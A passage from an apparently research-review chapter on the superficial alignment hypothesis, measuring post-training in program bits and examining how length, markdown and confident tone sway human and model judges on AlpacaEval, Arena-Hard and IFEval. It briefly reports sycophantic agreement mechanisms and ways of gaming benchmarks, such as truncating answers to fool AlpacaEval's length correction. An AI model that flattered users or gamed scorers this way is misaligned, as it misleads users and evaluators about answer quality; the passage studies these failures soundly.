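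One question was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. Laubrock found that post-training made the answers worse, lowering their d′ score by 0.34 on average. A d′ of zero means a judge cannot tell the two kinds apart, and a negative d′ means it tends to get them the wrong way round. After a drop of 0.34, a model that started at chance would rate the AI text as more AI-like in about 41 percent of pairs instead of 50.

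The other main test used negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The probes again separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly. Post-training corrected these answers. It had thus worsened one judgment and improved the other, although the base models contained the relevant information in both cases.

Laubrock considers his results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis in terms of how the models represent the text. But in the two models whose developers had released intermediate versions, the parameter changes that worsened authorship judgments were in the early layers. An output layer trained by Chen and colleagues' method might not capture such a change, even if tuning had added no knowledge. Laubrock did not test multi-step arithmetic, so his results don't show whether the remaining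 part of the GSM8K gain comes from this kind of change.

He also trained one base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 added examples of news texts correctly labelled by authorship. The added examples improved the model's answers about newspaper and textbook texts but reversed its answers about chat messages, though its representations of the texts changed little. A small dataset can thus improve some of a model's answers and worsen others.

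*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that go along with a user's stated opinion. The base model already has the mechanism for this. Post-training barely changes the components that retrieve the answer but more than doubles the effect of the strongest components that carry the opinion.

Comparing outputs can also miss changes that become visible only in later training. Huang and colleagues tuned models towards a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and then weakened it with other training. When they trained the models on the original kind of data again, the behaviour returned much faster than the models had first learned it. They explain that earlier tuning can have little remaining effect on a model's output probabilities and still strongly affect how it responds to further training.

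## A formal definition of superficial alignment

Researchers have cited a thousand training examples, a thousand-token prompt and a retrained output layer as evidence that tuning adds little to a base model. These are hard to compare because they are measured in examples, tokens and parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., ICML 2026) treats every way of tuning a model as a computer program and measures the program's length in bits.

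### Tasks, scores and program length

The definition builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A short program can print "ab" a million times, but a program that prints a million random letters has to contain all of them in some form. Vergara-Browne and colleagues extend this to tasks, where a program has to handle many inputs and may succeed on only some of them.

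They define a task T by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S that gives a number to each pair of input and output. For grade-school mathematics, S(x, y) is 1 if the answer y solves the problem x, and 0 if not. A program P then has the score

score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))],

which is the average of S over problems x drawn from p. In this case it is the program's accuracy. The task complexity C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program whose score is at least δ.

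A program that solved 90 percent of such problems without a language model would probably be very long, because it would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. It can be much shorter if it can run a language model. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use the model's weights, θ, which don't count toward its length. Subtracting this from the length of the shortest program without the model gives the information that the model contains about the task at that score. Suppose the shortest program had 10 billion bits without the model and 50,000 with it. The model would then supply all but 50,000 of those bits.

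The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that many tasks of practical interest have a high C(T_δ) but a low C(T_δ | θ), where θ is a pretrained model and δ is a fairly high score. This version doesn't use the terms "knowledge" and "formats", which LIMA left undefined. Only the program's length matters, whether it supplies a fact, a method or a layout.

### Examples, parameters and prompts as programs

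No general procedure can compute task complexity, but any working program sets an upper limit on it. If a program of 5,000 bits scores 70 percent, the complexity at 70 percent is at most 5,000 bits. The team wrote such programs in Python and counted the script plus any data or weights it loads. They did not count Python's libraries, which they treated as part of the machine.

To represent tuning on a small dataset, the program contains the training examples and trains the model on them before it answers anything. The examples take up less space because the model helps to compress them. A token to which the model gives probability q takes about −log₂ q bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10. The program decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch.

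A program that changes a few parameters contains their new values, usually at 16 bits each. The experiments used LoRA, a standard method that keeps the model's large matrices fixed and trains small corrections to add to them. A program that uses a prompt contains the compressed text and places it before each question. The prompts were either plain lists of solved examples or URIAL-style prompts, which also explain the task.

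If a base model needed 2 bits per token on average, LIMA's 750,000 tokens of training data would take about 1.5 million bits, and URIAL's original prompt about 2,000 bits. The order was similar in the experiments, where prompts scored best among the shortest programs, small training sets among those of medium length, and stored parameters among the longest. The three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis therefore come from three ways of looking for a short program.

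*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how so few bits can have such a large effect. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single solved example shows the model which reply the user wants and doesn't have to teach it to add.

### 545 bytes of mathematics

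Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three models with openly released training data: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion). They used versions from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Without any adaptation, these models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. The program is about 545 bytes, the length of a short paragraph, while the model's weights take about 64 gigabytes.

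| Base model and task | Score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 78.4% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | 67.6%, its best | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 58.4%, its best | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |
| Olmo3-7B, English to French | 34.43 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | 68.5%, its best | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) |

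BLEU measures how far a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation, and the unadapted Olmo3-7B scored 22.63.

Most of the 4,358 bits is ordinary code. The scripts for prompts and small training sets take between 2,832 and 3,704 bits, which leaves roughly 650 to 1,500 bits for anything mathematical. That is at most about 190 bytes, too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve most of the problems it got right. This is strong evidence for LIMA's claim that such abilities come almost entirely from pretraining.

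A large gain from a short program is weaker evidence that the program improved the model's reasoning, because the base models' low starting scores may understate what they could do. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a trial in which special chat markers were added to some training data. The trained model then wrote these markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 percent to 0. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the scoring software, which could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02 percent. A short program could produce a large gain by fixing a problem like this, and its length would not show that it had done so.

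On IFEval, all three models needed programs slightly over 10⁷ bits, or more than a megabyte, to reach their best scores. That is tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining, but thousands of times longer than the program that took Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent in mathematics. A prompt is far too short to hold that much information, and the longer programs drew on a large supply of training data. IFEval has no training set, so the team built one from 15,000 prompts written for the purpose. A version of Olmo3-32B already trained on such prompts by reinforcement learning wrote ten answers to each, and the team kept 37,000 distinct answers that followed the rules. The method measures only the length of the finished program, not the work of producing it, so a short program can still take a lot of work to find.

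### Shorter programs after post-training

The team repeated the measurements on the developers' post-trained versions of the models. The base Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 25 million to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either score. Post-training also raised the best scores. For SmolLM3, the best GSM8K score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, and the best IFEval score rose from 49.6 to 70.5 percent.

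Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this as a precise account of what it means for post-training to bring out what a model learned in pretraining. The pretrained model could already perform strongly, but only with a long program, whereas after post-training a very short one is enough. Post-training has moved information the program used to supply into the weights, which don't count toward the program's length.

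The same drop would occur if post-training had taught the models these two tasks from scratch. Both developers included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in their post-training, and the team acknowledges that this could partly explain the result. To separate the two effects, they repeated the comparison on translation and e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but they do not discuss the results.

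Post-training may not account for all of the improvement either. The paper's appendix counts only the developers' first stage as pretraining. If the comparison starts from there, it also includes a middle stage of training, which used 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and 150 billion for Olmo3. *Olmo 3* reports that its middle stage included instructions, mathematical problems and worked reasoning, and that a trial mix with instructions and reasoning scored 48.7 on the developers' mathematics tests, compared with 43.1 for a mix without them.

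### Replies to two critics

Raghavendra and colleagues found that mathematics scores keep rising as the training set grows, and concluded that the hypothesis was an oversimplification. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis needs a target score, which is why their definition includes δ. Some tasks may take very little information to do fairly well but a great deal to do extremely well. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 percent on GSM8K with a program the size of one photograph, and the team's largest programs did not improve much on that score. The team suggests that saturating the test may take considerably more information.

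On this view, the rising curves are correct, and the only dispute is over what they refute. The hypothesis can now be true of GSM8K at a score of 72 percent and false at 95 percent. This makes it more useful than LIMA's claim but harder to disprove, because a critic would have to show that short programs score badly on most tasks that matter, and the definition sets no thresholds for program length, score or number of tasks. The team found no principled cut-off between superficial and deep, so they report the whole curve of program lengths and scores.

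Chen and colleagues defined superficial knowledge as whatever a new output layer can learn, and found that this layer reproduced only part of the improvement in mathematics. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the method to Olmo3-7B, it produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives did. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single linear layer can extract. The layer is also large, which supports their view. At 16 bits per number, Llama-2-7B's output matrix takes about 2 billion bits, whereas Olmo3-7B reached its best GSM8K score with 5 million.

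However, the two teams measure different things. Retraining the output layer tests whether changing the end of the network is enough, while program length measures how much information the change contains. A very short program can still alter how every layer processes text. The reply therefore does not refute Chen's finding that better arithmetic depends on the earlier layers, even if "superficial" is the wrong word for it.

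Counting bits this way also weakens an argument made for the hypothesis. One compression method stores the difference between a base model and its tuned version in about one bit per parameter, and its inventors took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For SmolLM3, the stored difference would take 3 billion bits, while the full set of mathematics examples compresses to about 30 million. A program that stores the examples and repeats the training is therefore about a hundred times shorter than one that stores the difference.

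### How loose the estimates are

Every measured length is an upper limit, and some limits are probably far too high. SmolLM3's 50 billion bits for GSM8K is the length needed to store new values for all 3 billion parameters. Those values came from training on the full dataset, which takes only 30 million bits to store. A program that stored the data and repeated the training exactly should reach the same score with less than a thousandth of the length. SmolLM3's drop after post-training would then be much smaller than in the published figures, though still large.

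*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), also reports a very small update that works. It uses a form of LoRA in which all the adapted matrices share a few trained numbers, and fixed random matrices turn those numbers into corrections throughout the network. With 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 91 percent on GSM8K. A complete program would also need code to apply the numbers. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76 percent in the text and 88.2 percent in a table.

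With the same 13 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91 percent and supervised training only 83. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes the model learn every detail of the sample solutions, useful or not, while reinforcement learning rewards only what leads to correct answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted their models with prompts and supervised training, so reinforcement learning might find shorter programs. But the Qwen model had already been instruction-tuned, so its result provides little evidence about base models.

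*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters in pretrained models, which recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning. Recovering 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 1,600 bits.

The other half of the hypothesis, that these tasks are complex without a model, remains an assumption. Estimating C(T_δ) would mean finding the shortest program that does the task without a pretrained model, which the team considers too difficult. Their tests on an untrained Olmo3-7B with random weights give a hint. The best score they reached was 1.1 percent on GSM8K but 26.6 percent on IFEval, so a program can apparently satisfy a fair number of IFEval's rules, such as a ban on commas, using a network without pretraining.

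Donoway and colleagues propose a different count, meant to help distinguish bringing out an ability from teaching one. They add up the bits needed to encode each training answer just before the model trains on it, then subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new answers:

EDL = Σ ℓ(i) − n × L,

where EDL stands for excess description length, ℓ(i) is the cost of answer i, n is the number of answers, and L is the finished model's average cost for a new one. If four answers cost 9, 6, 4 and 3 bits, and the finished model needs 3 bits for each new answer, the EDL is 22 − 12 = 10 bits. Training on random labels gives an EDL of about zero, because nothing in them helps with new cases. A program that stores the training data has to pay for all 22 bits, including wording that teaches nothing.

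*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to real models on tasks that include arithmetic and instruction following. Eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a few bits from a single example were sometimes enough to elicit much of it. Donoway and colleagues use a simplified model of learning to show that format can still distort the count, because format alone can produce a rapid early gain before the ability itself improves. They recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself, which task complexity does not separate from format.

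### The score comes from outside

Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe models as "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned", to avoid confusion with research on AI safety. They keep "alignment" only in the hypothesis's name, for historical reasons. The wording matters because their definition measures how much information a model needs to score well on a given scoring function S, and whoever chooses S decides what scoring well means.

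In the earlier question about the price of a coat, the correct answer was plain and the wrong one was polished. If S is the verdict of a judge who skims, a few hundred bits of advice about headings and friendly openings might produce a high score. If the judge checks the arithmetic, the same advice might not change the score, and a program that reached the target might have to be much longer. The definition allows both tasks, so the same model can be superficially adaptable to one and not the other. For the same reason, a short program that wins many comparisons on AlpacaEval would show that the judge is easy to satisfy with the model's help, not that helpfulness takes little information.

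The definition also averages S over the distribution p, so a program that behaves badly on one prompt in 10,000 can still meet almost any target. Requiring good behavior on every input would take a different rule, such as using the program's worst score.

Honesty does not fit the definition as it stands, because S depends only on the input and the output, while honesty also depends on what the model represents as true.

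## Experiments on human and model judges

Answers from two models usually differ in several ways at once, so some researchers have changed one property of an answer at a time and measured the effect on the score.

### One wrong fact or a sarcastic tone

Feuer and colleagues ran such an experiment on Arena-Hard. They made four altered versions of the answers from their highest-scoring model, Magpie with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini compare each version with GPT-4's baseline answers. The table shows how much of its original score the model lost.

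| Version | Alteration | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | GPT-4o-mini rewrote each answer with as few different words as possible | 8% |
| Wrong | The researchers changed one important fact in each answer | 13% |
| Concise | GPT-4o-mini cut each answer down, removing tips and comments | 63% |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini rewrote each answer in a rude, jeering tone | 96% |

A model with a score of 40 would drop to about 37 with bland answers, 35 with wrong ones, 15 with concise ones and below 2 with sarcastic ones. The team concludes that model judges penalize an unusual style severely and major factual errors fairly lightly.

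The alterations differ in size, however. In the printed example, a user asks about building a chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files, and the original answer is several hundred words long. The wrong version reverses one bullet point to recommend formatting the data inconsistently. The sarcastic version mocks the user or the task in almost every line. To compare the judge's sensitivity to errors and to tone, the team would have had to vary the amount of each, for instance by adding one sarcastic sentence or ten wrong facts.

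The judge's instructions also account for some of the losses. The team's new instructions list correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, without saying how to weigh them. Because they call for a friendly tone, the judge was right to mark sarcasm down, though perhaps not by 96 percent. The loss for concise answers is harder to justify, because the instructions say not to favour longer responses. Some of that loss may still be deserved, since the concise version in the printed example names two tools for reading PDFs but omits what each one is for.

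Arena-Hard's usual instructions tell the judge to write its own answer first and to correct any mistakes it finds. The new instructions forbid the judge to write its own answer, which may have made errors harder to notice. In a separate test, leaving out the judge's own answer hardly changed how it ranked models, but that test had no planted errors.

A model could make a significant mistake in every answer and lose only 13 percent of its Arena-Hard score, at least with this judge and these instructions. A high score is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether the judge missed the mistakes or detected them and gave them little weight.

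A polished appearance does not always raise scores, either. When the team inserted references into another model's answers to make them look authoritative, the score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

### A correlation of 0.999

Feuer and colleagues also asked four model judges to rate the five qualities separately before giving an overall score. On average, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness. The researchers read this as a sign that the judges give style far more weight than the instructions imply.

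The figures seem to compare the average scores of whole models, and a model that writes better answers will usually score higher on several qualities at once. A judge that likes an answer may also rate everything about it highly (a halo effect). In that case, the style rating would follow from the overall impression instead of causing it. The order of the ratings may matter too, because style comes last in the instructions, just before the overall verdict, and a language model could easily repeat the choice it has just written.

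An analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o supports the halo explanation. The largest common factor behind the five ratings affected correctness, completeness and style almost equally. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.81 between a judge's ratings for style and correctness. Either the judge mostly forms one impression of each answer, or the better-written answers also tended to be more correct. The 0.999 is consistent with both, so the altered answers are much better evidence about what moves the score.

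### Setting style against correctness

RM-Bench tests reward models, the networks that supply the score in preference optimization. It avoids the problem of unequal alterations by presenting right and wrong answers in the same three styles. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each of its roughly 1,330 prompts comes with three preferred and three rejected responses. Each set of three has one concise response, one detailed response in plain text, and one detailed response with markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points.

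Each of the three preferred responses is compared with each of the three rejected ones, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. The preferred response has the more elaborate style in three "easy" comparisons, the rejected response has it in three "hard" ones, and the styles match in the other three. A reward model that scored only style would get all the easy comparisons right, about half of the matched ones, and none of the hard ones. A model that scored only content would do equally well on all three types.

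This design also shows when a correction has gone too far. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing corrections consistently raised accuracy on the hard comparisons but lowered it on the easy ones. A reward model that penalizes elaborate answers will also reject some that are correct. A better score on the hard comparisons therefore does not prove that a reward model has become better at recognizing good answers.

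Format can also reveal the preferred answer in a test of judges. In RewardBench, an older, widely used test, the preferred answer to a math problem often has its result in a box, while the rejected one has it after the heading "Answer". *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that this difference favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

### Correcting for length

On AlpacaEval, a model could raise its win rate simply by writing more. Dubois and colleagues therefore estimated what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's past decisions, in which the probability that the tested model wins is

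σ(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ),

where σ is the same function that turns reward gaps into probabilities in preference optimization. The number θ stands for the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The difference in length between the two answers is d, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The function tanh flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further. The coefficient φ says how strongly length affects this model's results, and ψ × γ adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction.

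To correct the score, the team sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for each instruction, and averages the results. Suppose strength and difficulty together contribute −0.4 on some instruction and a long answer adds 0.6. The predicted probability of a win is σ(0.2), or 55 percent. Without the length term, it falls to σ(−0.4), or 40 percent.

The table shows how the correction changed models' win rates when the prompt asked for concise answers, gave no instruction about length, or asked for as much detail as possible.

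| Model | Concise | No such prompt | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

Across the models tested, the correction reduced the typical variation between the three prompts from about 25 percent of the score to 10 percent. It removed nearly all of Mixtral's variation but left Claude 2.1 with a 12-point gap. The remaining variation isn't necessarily bias, since a model told to be brief may leave out something the user needs.

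The correction also moved GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places on the leaderboard. Several open models trained with preference optimization fell. The team suggests that their developers had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

Dubois and colleagues also report that the correction raised the score's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The improvement is suggestive but could be chance (p = 0.07). They concede that Arena voters may focus on surface features, so a closer match with Arena makes the corrected score a better predictor of votes but doesn't show that it measures accuracy better.

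AlpacaEval can still be gamed after the length correction. In one attack, a developer cuts an answer off after a few characters unless it is good and about as long as the baseline's, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. This raised one corrected win rate to 25.9 percent, although the uncorrected rate was only 3.7 percent. Limiting φ lowered the corrected rate only to 12.2 percent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved another model's corrected win rate between 23 and 29 percent just by changing the target length of its answers. Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed that even constant, uninformative outputs could get high scores on automatic benchmarks.

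### Errors that human raters miss

Replacing the model judge with people does not remove the problem. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to mark specific errors in model-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, and another group to rate the same outputs for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

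The team then told the models to answer in either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one, and hid these instructions from the raters. Some crowd workers marked factual errors, with instructions to consult Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

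| Tone the model was told to use | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most errors there. The researchers' error rates are imprecise because they checked only 300 examples across five settings, or about 60 per setting if divided evenly. The rise from 20.3 to 24.6 percent could easily be chance, though the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is hard to explain that way. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

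Gudibande and colleagues suspected that raters had missed errors in imitation models' answers because the answers sounded authoritative, and this experiment makes that more plausible. LIMA's crowd workers only had to choose the answer they preferred, so they had even less reason to check facts.

Hosking and colleagues also found a halo effect in people. They sometimes showed raters an answer the model had written for a different prompt. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and contradictions in it, although neither depends on the prompt.

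In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested errors and length together. They had GPT-4 write 12 types of answer to 40 general questions and edited the answers by hand where necessary. Minor errors were invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The judges compared the types in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A type rated g points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)) of their comparisons, which is 64 percent for a 100-point lead. The table shows five of the 12 types.

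| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

By these ratings, crowd workers would choose a long answer with several major errors over a short correct one about 58 percent of the time. The experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, would choose the short correct answer about 69 percent of the time. The experts' ratings are less certain because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

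GPT-4 rated the short correct answers well above long ones with major errors, but below long ones with several minor errors. Wu and Aji found that it sometimes preferred a flawed answer even after detecting the errors. However, its instructions asked it to consider the level of detail, and a 50-word answer usually has less than a longer one. The last two rows test style better because the answers are similar in length. Both model judges preferred answers with major errors in good English to correct answers in bad English, while the experts strongly preferred the correct ones.

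### Rating qualities separately

A single verdict can mix accuracy with length and grammar, so Wu and Aji asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. For accuracy, GPT-4 rated the short correct answers at 1158 and the long answers with several minor errors at 993, reversing its earlier order. Crowd workers hardly improved, rating short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with several major errors at 955. Separate questions help judges that can recognize the errors, but they don't ensure that raters check the facts.

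HELM Instruct applies the same idea to a benchmark by rating each response on five separate criteria. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare four models, with GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and two groups of crowd workers as raters. Claude 1.3 had the highest average ratings for understandability and harmlessness, while GPT-4 had the highest for helpfulness and completeness. A single win rate would not have shown this difference. Most models scored close to the maximum for understandability but lower for helpfulness and conciseness.

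Both model judges were stricter than people about conciseness, so they could apparently recognize a wordy answer when asked about it directly. In the Arena-Hard experiment, however, conciseness had almost no relation to the overall score. The two studies used different judges and instructions, but together they suggest that some of the bias arises when a judge combines several qualities into one verdict.

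### The case for model judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that model judges and people agree about 80 percent of the time, and defenders of model judges often cite such agreement. Wu and Aji point out that this figure excludes ties and inconsistent judgments, and that it falls to about 60 percent when they are included. In their own data, GPT-4's agreement with crowd workers was only slightly better than chance, but so was the experts', which makes crowd workers a doubtful standard for evaluating a model judge.

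Model judges agree more closely with people when researchers average ratings over many answers. In HELM Instruct, GPT-4's ratings of individual answers correlated with the two crowds' ratings at 0.66 and 0.56. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings over each of their seven sets of prompts, the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90. They conclude that GPT-4 is a decent substitute for human raters over hundreds of examples, but not on single examples. Averaging removes random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that people and the judge share.

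Model judges are also better than crowd workers at catching some errors. In the Elo experiment, long correct answers scored 621 points higher than long answers with major errors in GPT-4's ratings, but only 66 points higher in the crowd's. A developer who can't afford experts may therefore detect more errors with a model judge.

Better judging procedures can also raise models' agreement with people. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked model judges to reason step by step and score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth before giving a verdict. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a tie. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 7.5 points, to 71.0 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.5 points, to 69.5 percent. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically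 significant. Some of the improvement may come from declaring ties in close cases. The human verdicts are also preferences, so none of these figures measures accuracy.

Asking a judge to score accuracy is of limited use if the judge cannot tell which answer is right. JudgeBench tests this by asking judges which of two answers is correct. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that GPT-4o and leading reward models score only about 64 percent, where guessing would give 50. A reference answer makes the task easier, because the judge can compare both responses with it instead of solving the problem. But someone has to supply a correct reference, and many open-ended requests have no single right answer.

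### Has the bias shrunk?

Soumik made the most direct recent measurements, testing five model judges released in 2024 and 2025. In some pairs, the two answers had the same content, but one was in markdown and the other in plain prose. In other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. In the table, 0 means no overall preference and 1 means the judge always chose the markdown or the longer answer.

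| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five model judges strongly favored markdown, choosing it 73 to 97 percent of the time. To check whether markdown was simply easier to read, two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose it 57 percent of the time on average. This check is small, but it suggests that the model judges favor markdown more than human readers do.

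The results for length are mixed. Claude and GPT-4o slightly preferred shorter answers, but with only 50 pairs this may be chance. All five judges usually chose the complete answer when the alternative had been cut off, so they can recognize when length is useful. Soumik calls layout the dominant bias in every judge, although Llama's preference for length was slightly stronger than its bias for layout.

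Position bias seems to have shrunk. Wu and Aji's model judges tended to favour the first answer, while none of Soumik's judges showed more than a negligible preference for either position. Biases about length and layout can't be compared in this way because the older studies used different tests. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five judges, had the weakest preference for markdown, so the newer ones show no sign of steady improvement. These results may not apply to the stronger models released since.

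Researchers were still building tests for these biases in 2026. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, with 500 examples each for length, attractive formatting, flattery, emotional tone and other biases. Except in the length tests, the rejected answer is never more than twice as long as the preferred one, to keep length from distorting the result. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) altered answers in seven ways without changing their factual content. Four of the alterations left the answer's text untouched, and a human check found that the other three did not noticeably change its perceived quality. This makes any change in score much easier to attribute to bias than in the Arena-Hard experiment. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected real comparisons in which people had rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer, which shows that human preference does not always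 follow length and layout.

Reward models may also favour particular writing styles. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that an answer's resemblance to the typical style of a given language model explains, on average, only about 1 percent of the variation in how reward models rank answers, but 4 to 16 percent for certain styles. Even a small preference may matter, because preference optimization trains the assistant to raise the reward model's score.

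## Tests that check instructions by program

IFEval scores responses with programs, such as word counters, so a judge's taste for a confident tone or neat bullet points doesn't affect the score. Zhou and colleagues at Google (not the LIMA team) chose this method because they considered human ratings slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and model judges potentially biased. But a model can still raise its score without giving better answers, and training for a high score can make the answers worse.

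### Two instructions about the Tang dynasty

IFEval has 25 types of instruction in nine groups, the largest of which covers layout. The team wrote the prompts by adding one to three randomly chosen instructions to simple requests. They used a language model to find illogical combinations and to vary the wording, so that a model being tested could not succeed by recognizing one phrasing. They then checked every prompt by hand.

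In one prompt, the model has to describe what happened when the Tang dynasty ruled China, using the word "war" at least 8 times and "peace" at least 10 times. The two answers in the table are invented.

| Answer | "War" 8 times | "Peace" 10 times | Instructions followed | Prompt passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "war" 8 times and "peace" 10 times, with nothing else | yes | yes | 2 of 2 | yes |
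| An accurate history with "war" 8 times and "peace" 9 times | yes | no | 1 of 2 | no |

Across these two answers, the score by instruction is 75 percent and the score by prompt is 50 percent. The score by prompt falls quickly as prompts include more instructions. A model that follows each instruction 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 73 percent of prompts with three instructions.

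The history would still fail under IFEval's loose rule, because removing an opening line, a closing line or formatting marks cannot add a missing word. But a response that exceeds a word limit may pass once its first line is removed. The team therefore uses the loose score to supplement the strict one.

In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6 percent of the instructions and passed 76.9 percent of the prompts under the strict rule. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, followed 55.8 percent and passed 43.1 percent. The loose rule added about 2 to 4 points to each score.

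### Form without a judge's taste

None of IFEval's 25 instruction types concerns whether a statement is true. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) object in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that even nonsense can pass IFEval if it avoids commas or a forbidden letter.

Almost everything IFEval checks is surface style, such as length, layout and capital letters. But it counts bullet points only when the prompt requires them, whereas a judge who likes them may favour them in any answer. The IFEval score therefore measures how well a model follows instructions about style, regardless of whether anyone finds the style attractive.

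The evidence suggests that a small dataset is not enough for a test of form, although LIMA's claim that alignment mostly teaches a model which formats to use might imply the opposite. Learning to produce whatever form a user specifies is apparently harder than learning one assistant-like style. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), small selected training sets improved models on tests of knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, where the full dataset did best. The paper's explanation is that instruction following depends more on covering many kinds of instruction than on the quality of each example. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, the programs that gave base models their best IFEval scores were also more than a megabyte long.

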